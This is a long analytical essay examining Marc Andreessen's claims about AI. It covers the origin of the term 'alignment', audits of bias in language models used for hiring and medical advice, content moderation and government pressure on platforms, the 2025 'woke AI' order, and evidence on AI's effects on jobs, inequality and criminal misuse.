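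The history of the word "alignment" is nearly the reverse. *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where much early thinking about AI risk appeared, dates the first use in a paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to 2014. The paper was a research agenda from MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote about "value alignment" the same year. Nobody seems sure who coined the term. In another copy of the thread, a participant remembers Russell suggesting the word to MIRI, while Russell said the name was not his when asked at an event.

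*Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, another LessWrong discussion, traces the word "alignment" further. Two researchers had already used "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper that few people cited. By 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was writing about how to ensure that AI systems "don't competently pursue the wrong thing", a problem he then called AI control, and some time in the next two years he renamed his blog AI Alignment. OpenAI and DeepMind later used the word for their own teams. Apart from the 2002 paper, this is a history of people worried about losing control of capable machines.

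One participant in that discussion explains that they wanted a new word because "AI safety" had come to cover ethical and security problems of every kind, while "alignment" referred to the existential one. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a researcher in the field, confirms this and quotes the researcher's 2021 doctoral thesis, which describes "alignment" as the more specific term for existential risk. So Andreessen has the two words reversed. His link for aligning AI with human values even leads to the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter ten weeks earlier.

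His mistake is understandable, because by 2023 AI companies were using "alignment" for the training in which people rate a chatbot's answers and engineers adjust the model to earn better ratings. This training makes a model follow instructions, but it also teaches it to refuse requests for racist jokes. An investor who read the companies' announcements could easily have concluded that alignment meant making chatbots polite. Usage has kept shifting since, and the same essay on the two words quotes a researcher who recently said he does alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff".

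But Andreessen's only evidence that one group has taken over another's movement is the change of name. Jacobs objects in his notes that the people worried about AI are plainly not the people who want speech codes on social media, and observes that Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke". The confusion also matters for policy. Testing whether an AI agent will break into a company's computers is alignment work in the original sense, but someone who has learned from Andreessen that alignment means censorship may want to stop that work too.

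### Whose values?

Andreessen has a stronger case when he asks whose values a system will follow. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, separates two tasks that are both now called "alignment". "Aimability" means getting a system to do what its developer or user intends, whether or not the intention is good. "Goalcraft" means choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. According to the post, nearly all the technical work is on aimability, but Andreessen's question is about goalcraft.

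Making AI politically neutral requires the ability to steer it, as any other goal for AI does. Developers also cannot avoid the question of values by leaving a model alone, because the model then repeats whatever was common in its training text, including the opinions.

Andreessen relies on his own values when he promises every child a compassionate tutor, but Jacobs notices that he turns sceptical when somebody else mentions human values. Jacobs writes that Andreessen finds the idea of "help" clear but puts "harm" in quotation marks. A tutor that helps a child has to avoid harming the child, and somebody must decide what counts as harm.

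### A hiring tool and the four-fifths rule

The comparison between bias and hate speech fails in an ordinary case. Suppose a company uses software to choose whom to interview from 100 men and 100 women, and the software picks 50 men and 30 women. The selection rate is 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women, so the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US law against discrimination at work. Under its guideline (EEOC, 1978), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection method shuts out one group disproportionately. The company's ratio is well below 0.8, and it would have needed to pick at least 40 women to meet that threshold.

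The four-fifths rule is rough. If only ten men and ten women had applied, and the software had picked five and three, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance alone would often produce such a gap. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, a company that picked 5,000 men and 4,200 women would pass with a ratio of 0.84, although luck could not plausibly explain the difference. The 1978 text allows for both problems. EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) explains how the law applies to AI hiring tools and calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The agency issued it less than three weeks before the June essay. It gives a similar example, in which an algorithm scores a personality test and passes 60 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants.

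Failing the test doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The employer can show that the software measures something the job requires, and the question is then whether another method would predict performance about as well while excluding fewer people. The EEOC pointed out that AI makes such alternatives easier to find, because developers often produce several comparably good versions of a model before settling on one.

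None of this involves anyone's speech. The software has not insulted women or published an opinion about them, and a woman it rejects may never know it exists. The company can fix the problem by changing the model or no longer using it, and no one loses the right to say anything. The Supreme Court made a related point in 2006 in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, when it said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring will require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", but that this hardly makes the ban a regulation of speech.

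The hiring case involves a real dispute about values. If more men than women in a pool of applicants have the relevant experience, a tool that judges experience accurately will select more men. People on both sides can accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about what is fair. Some think the employer should then look for another method, and others think pressure to equalise the numbers is itself discrimination. The second view now prevails in Washington. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. In October the EEOC sent the White House a rule withdrawing much of them, although the statute itself still forbids unjustified adverse impact, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee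 Selection Procedures* (2026).

Some research on bias does concern speech. If an image generator draws every doctor as a man, or a chatbot fills its stories with stereotyped immigrants, the complaint is about what the system expresses. Researchers often call these representational harms and contrast them with allocative harms, in which a system gives or withholds something such as a job or a loan. Andreessen's comparison with hate speech has some force for representational harms but none for the hiring tool.

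### What audits of language models have found

Companies now use language models like the one behind ChatGPT to read CVs, and researchers can test them by changing only an applicant's apparent identity. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and colleagues (2025) had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned the applicants' social identities at random, so a consistent gap in scores had to come from the identity. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. At a given cut-off, the gaps changed an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

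That is a small effect and would easily pass the four-fifths test. If 50 per cent of one group got through and 47 per cent of another, the ratio would be 0.94. But one model can screen applicants for thousands of employers, and a three-point gap in a group of 100,000 applicants is 3,000 people.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that a simple instruction not to discriminate worked well in a bare hiring prompt. It no longer prevented bias when they added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top tenth of candidates. The models then favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with differences of up to 12 per cent in interview rates.

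The two studies disagree about Black men, probably because they used different models and prompts. Their disagreement is a good reason to test models, since the direction of bias is hard to predict. It also makes Andreessen's picture of "partisan social engineers" harder to believe. Someone who suspects that AI discriminates against white men would need the kind of audit that Karvonen and Marks ran.

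In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) tested the medical advice of nine models on 1,000 emergency-department cases, half of them real and half invented. They wrote 32 versions of each case, changing only the description of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as having high incomes. For some groups of gay and transgender patients, they recommended mental health assessments about six or seven times as often as doctors would have judged necessary.

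These experiments used written cases, not real patients or applicants, so they don't measure how often such models do harm in use. A doctor or recruiter may also overrule the software. Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim, Anna-Maria Gueorguieva and colleagues (2025) tested how far people do that in *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which 528 people chose job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Without biased advice, participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, they followed it up to 90 per cent of the time.

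Andreessen has since come close to worrying about the same thing. In a Free Press interview quoted in December 2024 by the conservative blog Hot Air, he predicted that people dealing with the health system, the education system or the government will be dealing with AI, and warned of a nightmare if that AI were "woke, bias, censored". A model that denies a patient a scan because of her income is an example of the biased AI he describes.

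### Who decides what is false

Andreessen's argument is much stronger on misinformation, where rules do restrict what people may say and officials have made serious mistakes. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It dropped the rule in May, after President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to look into a possible laboratory accident. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about emails from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, soon admitted this was wrong. Both companies suppressed something that people were entitled to argue about.

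Andreessen also says that governments applied "massive pressure". As evidence, he links to the Twitter Files, internal company documents that journalists published from December 2022, and to a post by Andrew Bailey, the attorney general of Missouri. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users were suing the Biden administration for pressuring platforms to remove posts about the pandemic and elections. In July 2023, a month after the essay, a federal judge largely agreed with them and restricted officials' contact with the companies.

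The case reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri*. In June 2024 the Court ruled 6–3 against the states and users because they lacked standing, the right to bring a case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that they had not traced the removal of their posts to the officials. The platforms had started restricting such content before the officials contacted them, and often used their own judgement. The majority did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the dissenters, thought that White House officials had probably violated the First Amendment. The ruling therefore neither vindicates the officials nor supports Andreessen's claim that this kind of conduct is "often outright criminal".

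Other evidence from that year supports his case. In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. In August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote to a congressional committee that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed his company in 2021 to take down COVID-19 posts, including jokes, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. He added that Meta itself had decided what to remove.

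People who study misinformation have also disputed how much of it there is. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, by Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan, David Rothschild and colleagues (2024), argues that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that it mainly reaches a small fringe who look for it. AI-generated fakes also appear to have disrupted the 2024 elections less than many experts expected. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, found 27 fakes that went viral during the British, French and European elections that summer, and no sign that they had changed a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections.

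That was reassuring about the systems of 2024, but it may not hold for later ones. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political questions with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The disappointing forecasts of 2024 do not prove that the subject was invented.

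### A slope that ran the other way

Andreessen accepts that any platform will have some restrictions, and that some content, such as child pornography and incitement to violence, is off limits almost everywhere. But he writes that the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability", because agencies and pressure groups will use any framework for removing terrible content to demand the removal of more.

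The claim that such people will always *ask* for more is plausible, but Andreessen conflates it with the claim that they will always *get* more. He also weakens his case by allowing for "certain exceptions", which he links to Twitter and Substack. Twitter was an exception because Musk had bought it, and a process that a new owner can reverse within months isn't inevitable.

American platforms soon relaxed their moderation more generally. On 2 June 2023, four days before the June essay, YouTube said it would stop removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election. In January 2024 Australia's online safety regulator reported that X, as Musk had renamed Twitter, had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30 per cent and its trust and safety engineers by 80 per cent. In January 2025 Meta, on whose board Andreessen sits, ended its fact-checking programme in the United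 States. It also lifted some limits on posts about immigration and gender, and said that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes.

Some of the organisations that Andreessen complained about also closed or shrank. He linked to a House committee's letter about its subpoena to the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office that worked against foreign propaganda. The office closed in December 2024 after Congress declined to renew it. He also linked to the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse and falsehood. It lost its founding director and much of its staff by mid-2024, after lawsuits and congressional investigations, although Stanford denied that it was closing the programme.

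Europe moved in the other direction. The European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act now place legal duties on large platforms, and critics complain that companies remove lawful posts to be safe. Even in the United States, a May 2025 law gives platforms 48 hours after a complaint to remove intimate images posted without consent. Before signing it, Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself too because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The remark was partly a joke, but it illustrates Andreessen's fear.

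Whether the retreat from moderation was good depends on which effects one counts. By Meta's own figures, its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half in the following months, while bullying and harassment became slightly more common on Facebook. A more serious case arose on X, where at the start of 2026 users were getting Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to remove the clothes from photographs of women and, in some cases, children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's regulator opened an investigation. The images were close to the content that Andreessen himself says nearly every society forbids, and trust and safety teams exist partly to prevent them.

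Jacobs replies more generally to the slippery slope argument with the Latin maxim *abusus non tollit usum*, which means that the misuse of a thing doesn't rule out its proper use. If misuse did, he says, there could be no laws at all. A legislature that fears creeping censorship can write narrow rules, give people a right of appeal and set an expiry date.

### The order on "woke AI"

By the end of 2024, Andreessen was more worried about censorship by AI than he had been in the June essay. According to UnHerd, he said in the Free Press interview that political control of AI was a thousand times more dangerous than political control of social media, then raised the figure to perhaps a million. MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, reported that David Sacks, whom Trump had picked to oversee AI policy, shared a clip of the interview with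 the comment "Make Orwell Fiction Again".

By then Andreessen had a good example of an attempt to correct a representational harm that had produced false history. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it drew America's founders and 1940s German soldiers as people of various races. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where a range was plainly wrong. But Google had done this to its own product, and within days, after the public laughed at the results, it stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

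On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order explains neutrality as not manipulating answers in favour of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion, and it lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideas that term covers. The same day, the administration published an AI plan that called for removing references to misinformation from the government's guidance on managing AI risks. In December the White House budget office told agencies how to write the order's requirements into their contracts.

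The order is narrower than a censorship law. A government may decide what it buys, the order advises hesitation about regulating private AI models, and a company can refuse the contract. The order's demand for truthfulness is also reasonable, and the Gemini pictures would have failed it. But somebody has to decide which answers are neutral. If a model explains to a civil servant how hiring discrimination can happen without anyone intending it, the official who manages the contract may have to judge whether it is stating a finding or promoting a dogma. Since AI companies prefer to maintain one model for all their customers, that judgment could affect the answers given to people who have nothing to do with the government.

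Bailey, the state attorney general whose post Andreessen had cited against government pressure, went further in the same month by threatening companies over an opinion their software had expressed. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots, asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, had supposedly put Trump last. He called the answers misleading, suggested that they might break consumer law, and demanded internal documents about how the companies had trained their systems.

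These events make Andreessen's worry more serious. He said that governments would want to control what AI says, and within about two years they were trying to. But the events also undermine his account of who does it. In the June essay he blames American coastal elites and their "niche morality". His only evidence of public opinion is a link to a *New York Times* poll, which surveyed Americans and so can't show what "most people in the world" think. The officials of 2025 despised the elites' morality and had come to power promising to end censorship, but like the people he blames, they were in a position to put pressure on a few large companies.

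If that is the cause, dismissing the trust and safety staff won't remove it. Limits on official pressure, such as the one the Supreme Court confirmed in *Vullo*, apply whoever is in office. A requirement that companies publish the instructions and rules they give their models would also apply to any administration, and it would let outsiders see when an official's preferences had shaped them. Andreessen's remedy of many competing and open-source systems would help as well, since nobody can pressure all of them at once. But the hiring tool would still need an audit, because applicants can't choose which system reads their CVs.

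## Jobs, inequality and criminal misuse

Andreessen responds to concerns about bias and misinformation mostly by criticizing the people who raise them. On jobs and inequality he argues from economics, and a reader can check each step. He then turns to crime, the one everyday danger he accepts as real, and claims that existing laws cover it.

### The lump of labour

Andreessen writes that people who expect AI to cause mass unemployment commit the lump-of-labour fallacy. This is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so people lose every task a machine takes over. The British economist David Schloss coined the phrase in 1891 to describe workmen who held back their output to leave enough work for others.

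In the text that a16z published, Andreessen replaces this picture with a chain of effects:

1. A new technology lets a business make the same product with less labour and material.
2. The product becomes cheaper.
3. Its customers have money left over, which they spend on other things.
4. Businesses expand to meet the new demand, new industries appear, and they hire the people whom machines replaced.
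5. Wages rise too, because each worker produces more and an employer who won't pay for that will lose the worker to one who will.

Suppose an agency employs 100 translators, who each produce 10 pages a day, and sells each page for $40. With AI, each translator produces 20 pages a day, and the price falls to $20. If customers now order 1,500 pages a day, up from 1,000, the agency needs only 75 translators. But customers now pay $30,000 a day instead of $40,000, and they will spend the $10,000 they save on other things that somebody has to make. If they instead order 2,500 pages, the agency needs 125 translators. Economists can't say in advance which will happen, because it depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price.

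Andreessen is right that the amount of work in an economy is not fixed. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, yet the descendants of those farmers found other work. But workers can wait generations to benefit from new technology. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. A handloom weaver could have spent a whole working life waiting for the higher wages that Andreessen predicts.

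Andreessen's own historical evidence is weaker. He says that despite panics over outsourcing and automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages by late 2019 than ever before. The journalist Robert Wright objects in Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* that people who feared outsourcing were worried about jobs moving from one country to another. A world total can't show whether that happened, because a job that moves from Ohio to Guangdong doesn't change it. The total also tends to grow with the population.

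### The wage step

The last step of the chain is the weakest, because Andreessen uses the same gain twice, to cut prices and to raise pay. In the translation example, a translator produces 10 pages a day at $40 each before AI and 20 pages at $20 each afterwards. The daily output is worth $400 in both cases, so customers get the whole gain. The agency could pay translators more only if it kept the price above $20, but then customers would save less and create less demand elsewhere.

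His partial answer is that workers are also customers. If prices fall across the economy, everybody's wages buy more, which is largely how two centuries of technology made people richer. But that gain is spread thinly over the whole population, while the 25 dismissed translators bear the loss themselves.

For the wages of the affected workers to rise, several other things must be true:

- One more worker must still add a good deal to output. Wages follow *marginal* productivity, which is what an extra worker adds. In a call centre where software answers nearly every call, output per employee may be enormous, and a sixth supervisor may add almost nothing.
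- Employers must compete for workers, and workers must be able to move.
- The skill must stay scarce. If AI lets a beginner do work that used to take ten years to learn, more people can do it and employers needn't pay as much.
- The new work must go to people. If a machine can do the new jobs as well as the old ones, extra demand for goods doesn't become extra demand for labour.

In the October manifesto Andreessen relies on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which he says "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from employing one, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. Similarly, people would keep working even if AI were better than they are at everything, so long as machine time was scarce and had better uses. But if an employer can rent another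 copy of the software for $1 an hour, using it for typing takes no time away from surgery, and nobody will pay a human typist more than about $1 an hour for the same work. Ricardo's principle implies that people will still have work to sell, but not that they will be able to live on the wages.

Andreessen considers the case in which machines replace all existing human labour. He says that prices would fall to almost nothing, spending power would soar, and entrepreneurs would hire "as many people and AI as they could". But if pay also falls, people are better off only where prices fall faster, and AI may do little to lower the price of land in a crowded city. A state could tax the owners of the machines and share out the money, but Andreessen rejects a universal basic income in his October manifesto, saying it would turn people into "zoo animals".

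### "All fake"

Andreessen had become more emphatic by April 2026, when he declared that "AI job loss" narratives were "all fake" and promised a "massive jobs boom", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. In May David George, a partner at his firm, called an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" in an essay that Fortune (2026) described as the fullest version yet of what the firm's founders had been saying for months. Horowitz had argued that AI had been advancing since at least 2012 without the predicted job losses. That is weak evidence, because the systems of 2012 could label photographs but couldn't draft a contract or fix a program.

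Andreessen went on Joe Rogan's podcast in the same month and said that future programmers would each be in charge of thousands of bots. He predicted the same change in writing, medicine and law. To argue that bots are better to work with, he imagined hiring someone to design an animated display for Rogan's studio. The designer spends two weeks on it and another week changing the colours, then gets angry when the client decides he liked the old version. Andreessen said a bot would happily try another dozen times, never gets drunk or sick, and "never files HR complaints".

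Critics on the left and the right saw Andreessen's remark on Rogan's show as contemptuous of workers. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said that Washington should tax AI agents more heavily than workers. Andreessen's remark also casts doubt on his argument that new demand will create work for people. If bots are cheaper, more patient and easier to manage, employers will prefer them for the new jobs as well as the old ones.

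He also told Rogan that programmers who use AI are working longer hours than ever. He said they could finish in a quarter of the time but stay up all night so their agents won't sit idle, and that the industry has started calling them "AI vampires". He meant this as good news, and it fits his view that the amount of work isn't fixed. But longer hours for programmers who already have jobs don't help graduates find a first job.

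### What the payrolls show

The dispute over AI and jobs now centres on that graduate. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study, used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month. It ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and measured changes in employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

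Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. This is a fall of about 19 per cent relative to the less exposed occupations, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The decline seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it occurs mostly in jobs where people hand tasks over to AI. Employment is flat or rising in jobs where people use AI to assist them.

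The same records support Andreessen on overall employment, which rose by about 6 per cent over the period in the sample as a whole and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say they see no widespread displacement. They also found that base pay had changed little, whereas Andreessen's theory predicts a rise for workers who suddenly produce far more. However, base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in technology companies.

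The three economists do not claim that AI caused the gap. In their 2026 summary of the findings, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they note that the gap shrinks once they allow for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. They also give reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. Interest rates alone wouldn't explain why young workers suffered and their older colleagues did not.

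SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so the initial weakness may have had other causes. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, describes this research as still at a very early stage.

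Some studies find much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records of their earnings and hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than one or two per cent. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, though they saw tentative signs of slower hiring among the young. Recent graduates do have higher unemployment than American workers overall, but Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures show that this began in 2021 and that the increase since then has been gradual.

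These results can be reconciled because the unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop or enrols for a master's degree doesn't raise it, but is missing from software companies' payrolls. So employers can cut entry-level hiring in some professions while unemployment hardly changes.

The national figures are also mixed. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected 90,000 new ones. But unemployment fell to 4 per cent, partly because the labour force shrank by 178,000 people, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). That is a low rate, and a forecast of mass unemployment by 2026 would have been wrong.

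The AI boom is also creating work. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) links it to the 95,000 construction jobs and 101,000 factory jobs added by October, after both sectors had cut jobs in 2025. This is an example of Andreessen's fourth step, although data centres will need fewer workers once they are built.

Other figures are less favourable to his case. Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026) reports that average pay grew 3 per cent over the year while consumer prices were rising at 3.8 per cent, so the typical hour of work bought slightly less than before. More than a quarter of unemployed Americans had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, which Indeed, the job-search site, called the highest share outside a recession since 1950. Tariffs, interest rates, fuel prices and immigration policy all affect these numbers, so nobody can tell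 from them what effect AI has had.

In *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter published by Andreessen's firm, a16z, Sternstein (2026) wrote at the end of October that "Job FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) had faded since May, illustrating this with a chart of news reports about AI and job loss. Headline counts reflect what editors think, however, and the Stanford gap was still growing in June. Andreessen's forecast that there would be no mass unemployment has held up so far, but his claim that the stories of job loss are all fake has not, unless he has a better explanation of why the youngest workers in exposed jobs are falling behind.

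### Who gets the value

After discussing jobs, Andreessen turns to the objection that the owners of AI will take all the gains and leave everybody else with nothing. He calls this a Marxist fallacy, arguing that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, so prices fall until everyone has it. His example is Tesla, which used the profits from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper models. He also points out that in 2023 anybody could already use advanced AI for free through Microsoft and Google. He concludes that customers, who will eventually include everyone on the planet, capture most of the value.

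In October he also cited the economist William Nordhaus for the finding that the creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of the value it creates, and concluded that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". Nordhaus's estimate, published in 2004, is an economy-wide average based on data on American business between 1948 and 2001. It counts only the innovators' extra profits above an ordinary return on investment, and it doesn't measure how the other 98 per cent is divided.

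Even if AI fits the average, the estimate doesn't rule out growing inequality. Suppose AI creates $10 trillion of value. The creators' 2 per cent is $200 billion, or $20 million each if 10,000 people own the companies. The remaining $9.8 trillion, divided equally among 8 billion people, is $1,225 each. Everybody is better off and customers have captured nearly all the value, but the gap between an owner and a customer has grown by almost $20 million. Andreessen has a good reply to sceptics who say that ordinary people will get nothing, but he hasn't shown, as he claims, that technology doesn't concentrate wealth. His leading example, a business plan that he says made Musk the richest man in the world, undercuts that claim.

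The cheap product also doesn't compensate people equally, because a translator who loses their job can use the same free chatbot as someone who keeps theirs. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2022 that automation explains 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in American wage inequality over the previous four decades, because it reduced the relative pay of people who did routine work. Andreessen blames inequality on housing, education and health care, which he says resist new technology and suffer from government intervention. He has a point, particularly about housing, but that is a reason to build more houses and doesn't show that automation is harmless.

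AI companies have published gloomier scenarios than his. In the most extreme of Anthropic's three scenarios for the American economy, labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030 and nearly one in five knowledge workers is without a job. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, which is hostile to the industry, stresses that Anthropic told investors at about the same time that its potential market was the pay of the world's knowledge workers. The scenario may therefore be partly a sales pitch. A smaller share also need not mean a smaller total income for workers. If the economy grew by more than a third, 45 per cent of it would be worth more than the old 60 per cent. At the 15 per cent annual growth that the scenario imagines, this would take a little over two years. Whether unemployed knowledge workers received any of the gains would depend on taxes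 and benefits, which Andreessen does not address in his argument about customers.

### Users and owners

Widespread use of AI also doesn't settle who holds power. On a podcast with Horowitz and Sacks in late 2025, Andreessen asked whether a few companies, governments or "super AIs" would own and control everything. He said the answer was already becoming clear, and that AI was "hyperdemocratizing" because it had about 600 million users and would soon have billions.

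Wright compares this to a student who reads Orwell's *1984* and concludes that its characters are free because everybody gets a television. He concedes that the analogy isn't exact, since a chatbot lets people learn and make things. But he argues that those who worry about concentrated power already assume that everyone will use AI. People will come to rely on it because it is valuable to them, and then whoever controls it can influence what they buy and how they vote. A company could quietly leave journals of one political leaning out of its training data, or steer users towards products without their noticing. Wright concludes that Andreessen can't use AI's popularity as a rebuttal, because the danger depends on it.

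One answer to Wright is that customers can leave. If several companies compete, and people can run open models on their own computers, a chatbot that manipulates its users will lose them once they find out. This is Andreessen's real case, and in the June essay it depends on his assumption that AI companies "have to function in a free market". But users must be able to notice the manipulation and switch easily, and switching may be hard when one assistant has years of a person's conversations. Wright asks for facts that would help, such as how many companies offer AI, how they are connected, and what data they trained on. He complained that no law forced companies to reveal their training data, but the European Union had begun to require a public summary of it in August 2025, and California followed in January 2026.

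Andreessen had made Wright's argument himself in the June essay. When he warned against "partisan social engineers", he assumed that the more people depend on a system, the more power its controllers have, which is equally true when the controllers are investors or chief executives.

### "Not already illegal"

Andreessen opposes banning AI to prevent criminal misuse. He argues that AI is mathematics and code, which anyone can learn, and that stopping its spread would take a world government with control of every computer. He proposes instead that governments enforce existing laws and that "good guys" use AI for defence.

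Andreessen lists hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank, making a bioweapon and committing a terrorist act, all of which are crimes. He writes that he is "not aware of a single actual bad use for AI" that people have proposed and that isn't already illegal. If a new one turns up, he writes, "we ban that use."

The last sentence makes the argument hard to refute. If existing law covers a bad use, we need no new law, and if it doesn't, we pass one. This is a reasonable policy, and it anticipates his firm's later slogan of regulating use. But it leaves "we don't even need new laws" as a factual claim about 2023, and that claim was false.

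Fake intimate images are the clearest counterexample. In 2019 Deeptrace, a company that tracked AI-made videos, counted about 14,000 online and found that 96 per cent were pornographic, nearly all using the faces of women who hadn't consented. Federal law already banned sexual images of identifiable children, including doctored ones, but publishing a fake nude of an adult was not a federal crime. Nearly every state had a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, but only a handful clearly covered fabricated ones. In May 2023, a month before the June essay, Representative Joseph Morelle of New York introduced a bill to make sharing such fakes a crime.

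Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, and Trump signed it on 19 May. The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person, real or made by AI, without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The law also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid complaint, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule.

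The law bans the use, which Andreessen could say is exactly what he recommended, but it also requires platforms to remove the images by a deadline. Victims first need the picture to disappear, and the person who posted it may be anonymous or in another country. Free-speech groups warn that the deadline will lead platforms to delete lawful images without checking. That is a real drawback, but anyone who wants to avoid it has to explain what victims should do in the meantime.

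The European Union has gone further with a new ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which applies from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The ban covers the companies that supply such systems as well as the people who use them. The wave of altered photographs that Grok produced at the start of that year explains why suppliers are included. Prosecutors can't easily pursue thousands of anonymous users one at a time, but a single company can change its software quickly.

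### A law without an enforcer

Discrimination fits Andreessen's claim much better, because it has been illegal in American employment since 1964, whatever tool the employer uses. The difficulty is enforcement. If hiring software unintentionally selects too few women, as in the example of the 100 men and 100 women, a charge of deliberate discrimination will fail. Disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind the four-fifths rule, fits such a case because it doesn't require intent.

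On 23 April 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority. Supporters of the order argue that the doctrine pushes employers to hire to meet demographic targets to avoid lawsuits. That September the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, according to the Associated Press.

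The order did not change the Civil Rights Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software he says turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed him to press his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Lawsuits like his are rare because an applicant sees one rejection, and only the employer or the software company has the selection rates that would reveal a pattern. A government agency can demand those figures before anyone has proof, but federal agencies have largely stopped doing so in this area.

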